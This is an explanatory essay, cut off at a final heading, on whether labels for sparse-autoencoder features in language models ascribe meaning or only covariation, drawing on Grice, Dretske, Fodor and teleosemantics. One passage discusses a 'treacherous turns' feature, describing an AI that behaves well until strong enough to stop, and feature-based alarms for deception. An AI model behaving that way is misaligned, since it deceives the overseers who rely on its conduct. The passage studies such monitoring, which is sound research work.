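# Do labels for features in trained neural networks ascribe meaning or only covariation?

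## What does it mean to label a feature?

A feature label is a word or short description that someone attaches to a pattern of activity inside a trained neural network. Published examples include "Golden Gate Bridge", "sadness" and "sarcastic praise". Most come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. Because a label replaces a long list of numbers with readable words, it is easy to read too much into it. A researcher who labels a pattern "Golden Gate Bridge" might mean that it tends to occur when a text mentions the bridge, that the network relies on the pattern because of that link, or that the pattern represents the bridge, much as a word or a thought does. In the last case, some of the pattern's occurrences could be mistakes. These claims need different evidence, and researchers do not always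 make clear which one they intend.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of naming a network's internal parts to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn neurons that encode interpretable properties. By 2016, researchers had inspected recurrent networks (an earlier design for processing text) by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

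### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Each position in a list of activations is loosely called a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word more strictly, for one intermediate dimension in the feed-forward part of a layer, and count a neuron as having fired when its value is above zero.

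A list of activations is also a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Moving along a direction in that space usually changes many neurons at once. We calculate how much of a direction a list contains by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the list (3, 4) contains 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 of the direction (0.6, 0.8). The list (4, −3) is just as large but contains 0, because it is at right angles to the direction.

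Researchers turned to directions because neurons proved to be poor units. Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), quotes an example from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, in which one unit in an image classifier responded to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no single description fits it well. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each of many patterns its own direction, with a little interference between them, and any one neuron will then take part in many patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on this hypothesis, which it describes as pragmatically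 useful but not yet tested very much.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition holds, the interesting directions are present in the activations, but nobody knows which they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to find them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a latent.

Templeton and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized production model. They took activations from halfway through the model, from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be one such activation, a list of $D$ numbers. The SAE first computes how active each latent is:

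$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The index $i$ picks out one latent among $F$. The list $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ holds $D$ learned weights, the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation above, and $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The SAE then builds a copy of the activation:

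$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Each latent has a second learned direction, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$, and contributes to the copy in proportion to its activity; $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is another offset. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \big[\,R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x})\,\big]$$

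The average runs over the training activations. $R$ is the reconstruction term, the squared distance between the activation and its copy, and $S$ is the sparsity term:

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $x_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the $j$-th numbers in the activation and in its copy, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. The sparsity term adds up the activity of all latents, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Penalizing this sum pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking every activity and lengthening the directions to match. The number $\lambda$, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, determines how heavily training weighs sparsity against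 accuracy.

The three trained dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the dictionaries' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The training objective contains nothing about bridges, sadness or any other subject matter, or about how the rest of the model uses a direction. A latent that captures variation which later layers ignore lowers the loss just as well as one they depend on. Templeton and colleagues call the objective a proxy for interpretability, which is what they wanted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the dictionary training produces is not the only possible one. Researchers therefore have to establish after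 training what a latent means or does.

### From a latent to a label

After training, a latent is identified by a number, such as 34M/31164353 in the 34-million-latent dictionary. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the latent's activation at every token, and keep the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they displayed from the top 20. A person or a prompted language model then reads the passages and summarizes what they have in common as the label.

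In a schematic example from Feldhus and Kopf, the top passages for a unit are about the writer's strongest childhood memories, an appreciation of the power of science, and the most rewarding parts of a career. The model that reads them returns the description "Personal experiences or opinions". This procedure became common after Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Others soon applied it to SAE latents. Researchers usually also score each description by how well it predicts activations on other text.

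Researchers sometimes treat the first summary of a feature as a hypothesis and test it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. They tested whether it was specific to Python by trying C and Scheme, and it fired there too. They then tested whether it detected typos in general by putting the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it did not fire. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, in code without typos. They settled on errors in code as the label, adding that they had not shown the latent to cover all kinds of error. A label tested this way is much better supported than one that rests on twenty passages, but every test was still a test of when the latent is active.

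### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known case is latent 34M/31164353, whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any latent. It also responded to a picture of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

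Weaker activations fit the label less closely. They occur on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments, including other landmarks in San Francisco. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). It rated the strong activations as all highly consistent with the label and the weak ones as less so. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, argues that naming the feature after its top examples gives "a false sense of security", because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature activates. Both observations can be true, because the label describes the strongest activations and a list of top examples leaves out the weak ones.

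The researchers also clamped the feature, holding its activation at ten times the highest value they had recorded while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answers that it has none, but with the feature clamped it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", as Anthropic reported in announcing the work. The company then put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the label only from contexts where the feature was active, and they intervened where it was inactive, so their method did not guarantee that the effect would match the label.

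### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams collected passages in which interpretability researchers use it for two different things, sometimes within one paper. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network, but they also write of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of a dog. In their 2022 paper on superposition, Nelson Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, but elsewhere in the paper they describe features as directions in activation space.

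Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory. In a network, a neuron or a direction is a candidate vehicle, and a particular bridge or the property of being red is a candidate content. Identifying which part of a vision model does the representing therefore doesn't answer the separate question of what the model represents, such as whether it represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

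The ambiguity has persisted since Williams's article. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, which is the vehicle sense. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which is the content sense. In *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four current uses of the vehicle sense alone (single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements, and nodes in a circuit). Their own definition is purely geometric. They define a feature as a subspace of the representation space and treat whether it is interpretable or meaningful as a further, empirical question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs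 Philosophy*, require more. As a first approximation, they say a feature involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, which the model must exploit to carry out a task.

The geometric definition of "feature" is safer here because it leaves open whether labels ascribe meaning. If the definition also included a correspondence with the Golden Gate Bridge, or the model's use of that correspondence, then calling 34M/31164353 a feature would already assume part of what its label is meant to convey. It is clearer to use "feature" for the internal pattern, "label" for the words people attach to it, and "content" for what the pattern represents, if anything.

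### Three readings of a label

On the weakest reading, a label makes a covariation claim: the feature tends to be active when the named thing is present. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature this comes to

$$P(\text{bridge} \mid \text{feature active}) > P(\text{bridge}),$$

where "bridge" means that the text or image involves the bridge. The claim is modest, and it survives a great many irrelevant activations. Suppose that one passage in 100,000 concerns the bridge, but one in ten of the passages that activate the feature. Then nine activations in ten have nothing to do with the bridge, and yet the feature makes the bridge 10,000 times more likely. The labelling procedure is a search for exactly this kind of link, and on its own it can support no more. Joshi and colleagues make the point about machine-written descriptions: such a description may predict when a feature activates on fresh text,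 but researchers often want to conclude that the feature corresponds to the concept named, and the prediction does not establish that. Even the covariation claim has a part that is hard to check. Templeton and colleagues could rate whether the bridge was there when the feature fired. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably it fires when the bridge is there, and offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check.

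A use claim adds that later parts of the network rely on the feature because of that link. If this is true of the bridge feature, then removing its activation during an ordinary run on a passage about the bridge should make the model handle the passage worse in ways related to the bridge. The clamping experiment provides only indirect evidence for this. Anthropic concluded that features "aren't just correlated" with concepts in the input but also shape behaviour, and the altered model's replies do show that pushing hard along this direction changes the output. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its recorded maximum, and the model may use the feature differently at normal strength.

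The content claim is the strongest. It holds that the feature represents the bridge, so some of its activations can be errors. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the feature's weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks. Activation strength may encode the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature may respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones. The SAE may have separated the directions badly, or directions that are only nearly perpendicular may interfere. Or the label may be slightly off. The choice among these explanations matters little to a covariation claim, which treats the other landmark as one more observation of when the feature activates. For a content claim, the choice determines whether the error is in the activation or the label. If interference is the cause, the feature misrepresented a landmark as the bridge. If the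 label is off, the feature may have correctly represented something broader, such as San Francisco sights, which the researchers mislabeled. Counting activations cannot settle which of these happened without some standard for what the feature is supposed to respond to, and most of the philosophical difficulty lies in saying where such a standard could come from.

### Why the reading matters

In 1976, long before SAEs, Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a polemic against what he called wishful mnemonics: names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He objected that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND assumes, without showing it, that the program understands something, and may mislead himself as well as his readers. He advised calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could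 be convinced that it carries out some part of understanding.

It is about as tempting to read too much into a feature label as into one of McDermott's mnemonics, because the evidence concerns when the feature is active, while the label is an ordinary word with all its usual meaning. Feature labels do have more initial support. McDermott's programmers chose a name before the code had done anything to justify it, whereas an interpretability researcher chooses one after looking at activations. A feature can also have a neutral identifier, such as 34M/31164353, comparable to McDermott's G0034.

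This can mislead someone who relies on a label. One latent in the 34-million dictionary is labelled "treacherous turns", which in AI safety refers to a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. The top passages behind that label concern an acquirer's bait-and-switch, a prosecutor who need not keep his word, and platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market. The label is reasonable as a covariation claim about betrayal in text. A safety team that used the feature as an alarm should expect it to go off whenever the model summarises a business story like these. A team that wanted to make the model more trustworthy by turning the feature down would need the use claim. A team that took the alarm as evidence that the model was planning a betrayal would be inferring more than the content claim supports, since a system can represent a betrayal without planning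 one. Templeton and colleagues likewise caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things when they discuss their deception features.

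## How does covariation differ from meaning?

The verb "mean" expresses one relation in "the child's spots mean measles" and another in "three rings on the bell mean the bus is full." Grice (1957) distinguished the two in *Meaning*, and philosophers still use his distinction to separate signs that only covary with something from signs that can misrepresent it.

### Natural and nonnatural meaning

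Grice used the term "natural meaning" for the way spots mean measles or a budget means a hard year. Three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full, have what he called nonnatural meaning. He gave five tests for telling the two apart.

| Test | "Those spots mean measles" | "Three rings mean the bus is full" |
|---|---|---|
| Can the speaker add that it isn't so? | No. If there are no measles, the spots did not mean measles. | Yes. The conductor may have made a mistake. |
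| Can we speak of what is "meant by" the sign? | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that somebody meant something by it? | No | Yes. The conductor did, or should have. |
| Can quotation marks go around what follows "mean"? | No | Yes. The rings mean "the bus is full". |
| Can we restate it with "the fact that"? | Yes. The fact that he has spots means that he has measles. | No. The new sentence may be true, but it has a different meaning. |

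The possibility of a mistake matters most for feature labels. If a feature's firing means, in the natural sense, that a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, then a firing on a text about Alcatraz that doesn't mention the bridge is not a mistake, because that firing did not mean the bridge. A covariation claim is weaker still, since it requires only that a mention of the bridge be more likely when the feature fires. The content claim requires the kind of meaning the bell has, where the rings mean "the bus is full" even if the conductor has miscounted.

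Grice also considered whether a well-established causal link might be enough for nonnatural meaning. On a theory he took from Charles Stevenson, a sign has meaning if a state of mind tends to produce the sign, and the sign tends to produce that state of mind in an audience. Grice objected that a man who expects to go dancing will often wear a tail coat, and anyone who sees him in it will often infer where he is going. Yet putting on a tail coat does not mean, in the nonnatural sense, that one is going to a dance, so someone who wears one to a funeral may mislead onlookers without telling them anything false.

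This bears on the use claim as well as the covariation claim. If passages about the bridge activate a feature and the feature then makes the model write about the bridge, it has the right sort of causes and effects, but the coat has them too. Stevenson's theory also had trouble separating meaning from what people infer. Telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe that Jones is tall, but being tall is not part of what "athlete" means.

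Grice's own account of meaning does not transfer to features. On his account, roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention, but nobody utters a feature's activation. The account also relies on intentions, which are mental states that already have content, so it cannot explain how internal states come to have content.

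Philosophers of mind still required that a representation could be wrong, but looked for another explanation of how a state could meet that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the requirement seems essential. If a representation applies to all and only cats, then applying it to a dog must count as a mistake. The same article distinguishes a representation's content from its target, the thing someone applies it to on a given occasion. A person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat misrepresents it, because the target is the paper but the content is *cat*.

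### Mutual information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study communication, has a standard measure of how strongly two things covary. Let $A$ be 1 when a feature fires and 0 when it is silent. Let $T$ be 1 when the thing its label names is present and 0 when it is absent. Their mutual information, in bits, is

$$I(A;T) = \sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} p(a,t)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a,t)}{p(a)\,p(t)}$$

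Each term compares how often two values occur together, $p(a,t)$, with how often they would if the feature and the thing were independent, $p(a)\,p(t)$. If they are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the two share no information.

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of the feature firing or staying silent with the thing being present or absent. Some mistakes would have to be among the cases where the feature fires and the thing is absent. These cases enter the formula as one more frequency. They may weaken the link, but nothing in the sum marks them as cases where the feature should have been silent.

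The formula differs from meaning in two other ways. It gives the same value if $A$ and $T$ change places, although nobody supposes that horses represent a feature. It also gives the same value if we swap firing and silence, so a feature that fires exactly when horses are absent shares as much information with horses as one that fires exactly when they are present.

### Dretske's account of information

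Fred Dretske tried to build meaning out of information in a 1981 book, which he summarised two years later. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, pointed out, Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a channel might carry, whereas content belongs to a single signal. We can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. He therefore defined what an individual signal carries. A signal $r$ carries the information that $q$ if and only if

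$$P(q \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(q \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if its reading makes this certain. The link must also be lawful. If two rooms happen to be equally warm, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in and none about the other, because only its own room's temperature makes a difference to the reading.

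Dretske required certainty because a lower threshold would break inferences that information ought to support. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (0.91) and that it is heavy (0.91), but not that it is red and heavy, which has a probability of about 0.83 if the properties are independent. Information could be lost along a chain of signals in the same way, even if every link met the threshold. He also saw no principled way to choose a lower threshold. A person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, for example, does not know that it is red.

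In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Suppes thought the requirement of certainty was mistaken, though not fatal to the general plan. The obvious objection is that nothing is ever certain. Dretske answered that we work out the probabilities while holding background conditions fixed, such as the spring in the gauge being sound. He called these channel conditions and admitted that choosing them is partly pragmatic.

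On this definition, information cannot be false. That suits an account of knowledge, but people can believe falsehoods, so Dretske needed something more to explain belief. He compared belief to a map, on which a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. He thought learning could give a state in the head a similar role. A child who learns what birds are from examples and corrections develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state occurs without the information it developed to carry, and she has a false belief.

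Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II* and the chapter after it, doubted that a learning period could account for error. If an aeroplane can set off the child's state later, one might have set it off during the lessons too, so it is hard to see how the state was ever a perfect sign of birds. People also learn to identify things without becoming perfect at it, so there is no clear way to say when learning ends and error begins. The account also doesn't cover innate representations. By 1986 Dretske had turned to functions. On that view, a fuel gauge attached to a tank of water misrepresents the tank as full of fuel because the gauge's function is to indicate fuel.

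### The disjunction problem

*Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor 1984) made the general form of this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On the simplest causal theory, a type of internal state means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose that a state means *horse*, and that a cow seen through a window at night sets it off. We want to say that the state misrepresents the cow as a horse. But cows at night reliably cause the state, so on this theory it means *horse or cow at night* and represents the cow correctly. Cummins observed that, on this theory, any reason to call the state mistaken is a better reason to think that we misdescribed its content.

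Cummins rejected the reply that cows are not a reliable cause. He argued that almost any cause becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail, and that some errors are systematic anyway. For example, someone who takes every shrew for a mouse is wrong about every shrew. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considered the possibility that nothing is coloured. If so, colour experiences misrepresent objects in the same way every time, and she argued that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan have difficulty allowing for this.

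To see how the problem would affect a feature label, suppose a researcher runs 1,000 images through a vision model and records when one feature fires.

| Images | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 95 |
| Cows at night | 50 | 40 |
| Everything else | 850 | 5 |

A label counts as right on an image if the feature fires and the label applies, or if the feature doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply. "Horse" is right on 95 horse images where the feature fires and 855 other images where it doesn't, or 95.0% of all images. "Horse or cow at night" is right on 135 images where the feature fires and 845 where it doesn't, or 98.0%.

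Mutual information ranks the labels the same way. For "horse", the joint probabilities are 0.095 (fires, horse), 0.045 (fires, no horse), 0.005 (silent, horse) and 0.855 (silent, no horse). In that order, the four terms of the formula are

$$0.262 - 0.067 - 0.021 + 0.123 \approx 0.30 \text{ bits}.$$

For "horse or cow at night" they are

$$0.362 - 0.023 - 0.047 + 0.177 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

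So both measures favour the label on which the 40 cows are not errors.

Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1, also favors labels that cover more of the images that make the feature fire. When the feature fires, the probability of a horse is 95/140, or about 0.68, and the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 135/140, or about 0.96. To reach 1, the label would have to cover the five stray images too. A label that simply listed the 140 images would do this, and it would share about 0.58 bits with the feature, the most any label could. But under that label, no firing could count as an error.

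The disjunction isn't more accurate for every set of counts. If the feature fired on only 20 of the 50 cows, "horse" would be right on 97.0% of images and "horse or cow at night" on 96.0%. But if those 20 were the only cows standing side-on, "horse or side-on cow at night" would be right on 99.0%. A researcher might still reasonably prefer "horse" because it is shorter and more natural, but that preference doesn't come from the data.

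### Two repairs

One fix is to consider only how the feature behaves under good conditions. If it picks out horses in daylight, then it means *horse*, and its responses to other things in the dark are errors. But this requires a way to identify good conditions without defining them as those in which the feature gets horses right. Daylight may not qualify, because darkness would be the normal condition for a network built to sort pictures from a night-time camera.

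Fodor proposed another repair in 1987, called asymmetric dependence. Cows at night set off the state only because they look like horses, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. But if someone learned to tell cows from horses, and cows no longer set it off, horses still would. The link with cows therefore depends on the link with horses, but not the other way around.

Cummins objected that this test breaks the two links in different ways. We break the link with horses by supposing that a horse-like look no longer triggers the state, but we break the link with cows by supposing that cows no longer look like horses. If we broke the cow link the first way, the horse link would break too, and the asymmetry would disappear. Cummins admitted that he had no conclusive argument, but he doubted that a condition that has to be applied so carefully could explain why a state means one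 thing rather than another.

In principle, a researcher could run this test on a network by retraining the model until the feature stopped firing on cows at night, then checking whether it still fired on horses. Cummins's objection would apply to this test too, because the result might depend on which weights the retraining changed.

Philosophers disagree about how much such proposals achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University considered the disjunction problem unsolved and the whole project a failure. The post's author thought Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

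### Near and far causes

A causal theory must also specify which link in a causal chain a state is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe the chain for a person looking at a dog. It runs from the dog through a pattern of reflected light to an image on the retina and then to brain activity. For a feature in a vision model, the chain runs from the animal to the camera, the pixel values and the activations of earlier layers. The feature may covary with every link in this chain.

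Dretske's account of information does not single out one of these links. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both. By the data processing inequality, if each link in a chain depends only on the one before, the feature shares at least as much mutual information with a nearer link as with a farther one. It therefore cannot share more with the horse than with the pixels.

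Dretske illustrated the difficulty with bacteria that have internal magnets, an example Cummins discusses. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer these bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is poisonous to them. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnets were wrong if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but correct if they represent the direction of the magnetic field. Taking the nearer cause as what is represented can turn any apparent error into a correct representation of something else.

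Dretske thought a more complex organism could rule out the near causes as what its internal state means. Suppose one internal state responds both to the magnets and to a temperature sensor. Neither the magnetic field nor the temperature always accompanies the state, but the direction of oxygen-free water does, at least in good conditions.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is somewhat like this, because no single string of characters or arrangement of pixels explains why it responds to several scripts and a picture. This is good evidence against very narrow labels, but the feature could still stand for a long list of alternative strings and pictures. Dretske saw the same problem in his own proposal and answered it by supposing that the organism keeps learning new cues, so that no fixed list of near causes would fit its whole history. A language model with fixed weights learns no new cues of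 this kind while it runs, so some fixed list of inputs, however long, does describe when the feature fires.

### Misrepresentation inside a network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, applies the problem to interpretability. In its example, a network that cleans up noisy images contains an activation vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network mistakes the cow for a horse and fills in the details of a horse. A researcher looking for the horse vector will probably search for one that is active if and only if horses are present. The real horse vector fails this test because the network is sometimes wrong, and the vector may even look polysemantic.

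In the invented example, 45 of the feature's 140 firings, almost a third, are on images without a horse. A researcher could describe this as a feature with mixed content or as a horse feature that sometimes fires in error, and the counts fit both descriptions. One reader of the dialogue added that the sparse autoencoder could be at fault instead, as it might be for the bridge feature.

Petersen also asks whose standard makes an activation wrong. We call a classifier mistaken when it labels a raccoon a cat, but only because we think it should pick out cats. Philosophers who want to explain content in natural terms need a standard that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Petersen compares a language model's statement that the Earth is flat to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers' interpretation. The same output may be a good prediction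 of the next token.

Better measures of covariation do not establish what a state represents. Landau and Keren examine studies that compare how different models arrange the same inputs in activation space. These studies can show that two models organise their inputs similarly, but not why a state in either model represents one thing rather than another. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlation. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared. Even a claim of covariation may therefore need a correction for the number of features searched in a large dictionary.

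Several readers of the dialogue thought the problem had a simpler solution. One suggested that researchers had been choosing labels from too narrow a range. If the feature fires on whatever looks like a horse, then "looks like a horse" is the right label and its firing is not a mistake. This chooses a nearer cause, as with the bacteria, and has the same drawback. The label would poorly describe a network that goes on to treat the animal as a horse in every other respect.

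Another reader argued that a horse activation caused by a cow is mistaken if and only if someone draws bad predictions from it, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. On this view, an observer who gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches has a state that may well mean *horse or cow at night*, while an observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong.

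This improves on counting activations because it can distinguish between the two labels in the invented example. If the network restores the noisy cow with a mane and hooves, that supports the label "horse". If it leaves the picture ambiguous between the two animals, that supports the disjunction.

But a prediction also has content. The network's output is an array of pixel values, and calling it a prediction that a horse is there already interprets it. During training, the output can be compared with a target, such as the clean image or the actual next token, but this comparison scores the whole output, to which many features contribute. As another reader noted, a feature might fire wrongly and do no harm because later layers correct it. The reply is progress because it introduces a standard for the network's output, but how that standard applies to a single feature still needs explaining.

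### Function and convention

A standard of correctness has to come from something besides the record of when a feature fires. It might come from function, which Wentworth and Petersen propose as a way to make sense of error, though Wentworth is not sure it is the right way. A heart that stops has failed because hearts are there to pump blood. If training shaped a feature to respond to horses, its firing on a cow could be a failure in the same sense.

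The other possible source is convention, which gives the bus bell and the map their meanings. Three rings mean that the bus is full because bus crews use them that way, and a conductor who rings three times on a half-empty bus has made a mistake by that standard. Nobody has agreed on what a feature's firing should mean. But a language model learns from text whose words have conventional meanings, and its features might get their standards of correctness from those words.

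## How can a function make an internal state correct or mistaken?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. A doctor can learn something from either effect, but only pumping is the heart's function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. The noise was a by-product that did not help. A thing's selected function is the effect that explains in this way why things of its type persisted or spread.

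Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on such functions, whether its own or those of the systems that produce and use it. They treat misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, so the standard of correctness comes from the state's history.

### Selected functions

Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, gave an influential definition of function in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Roughly, a part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and led natural selection to favour the part. Because this definition refers to the past, a part can have a function that it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If a gland's function were whatever it is now disposed to do, the damaged gland would no longer have that function,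 and its failure to secrete melatonin would not be a malfunction.

Something can also have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function.

The definition mentions selection because, without it, some effects would wrongly count as functions. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that a thing has a function if it is there because of some effect it has. By that definition, if a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Many philosophers also count only recent selection, since a penguin's flippers are not for flying even though they descend from limbs that were.

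Processes other than natural selection might also confer functions. Dretske appealed to conditioning, Papineau to learning, and Millikan to the spread of cultural items. Justin Garson has argued that it is enough for some items to last while others disappear, even if nothing copies them, so competition among connections in a brain would qualify. Philosophers disagree about which processes confer functions. Some reject the historical approach and follow Cummins, for whom a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Defenders of selected functions object that this view gives no satisfactory account of malfunction, which a theory of error needs.

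### From malfunction to misrepresentation

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Papineau uses Millikan's terms for this case, in which the calling monkey is the signal's producer and the responding monkeys are its consumers. On his account, the eagle call means that there is an eagle because looking up is the right response to an eagle, and it would still mean this if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes caused most of the calls.

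To see how such a call could evolve, suppose that ignoring a real eagle costs a monkey 200 times as much as a wasted glance. If $p$ is the chance that an eagle is there, raising the alarm pays whenever

$$200\,p > 1 - p,$$

that is, whenever $p$ is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Selection could therefore favour monkeys whose eagle calls are false 99 times in 100. The false calls bring no benefit, however. The true ones explain why the habit spread, so they determine what the call is for.

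The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles. In Papineau's general recipe, a consumer responds to a state $R$ with behaviour $B$ and has the function of achieving an end $E$. If $C$ is the condition that ensures that $B$ achieves $E$, then the producer has the function of producing $R$ when $C$ holds, and $R$ represents $C$. If $R$ occurs without $C$, it misrepresents. The recipe does not rely on intentions or thoughts, so it avoids the circle that made Grice's account unsuitable for internal states. A consumer interprets a state by acting in a way that suits some condition, without needing a further thought about that condition.

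Critics object that false representations sometimes succeed. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream that has dried up and come across a pool on the way. Papineau answers that the monkey was lucky, because its belief had the function of fitting its behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none. A harder case for him is the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. If so, the belief does some good because it is false. He replies that the belief has two functions, much as large earlobes might help with both hearing and body temperature, and that only the function of guiding action towards what a person wants fixes its content. This is plausible for beliefs, but it means that a state's functions do not settle its content until someone has said which of them counts.

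### Five accounts of one frog

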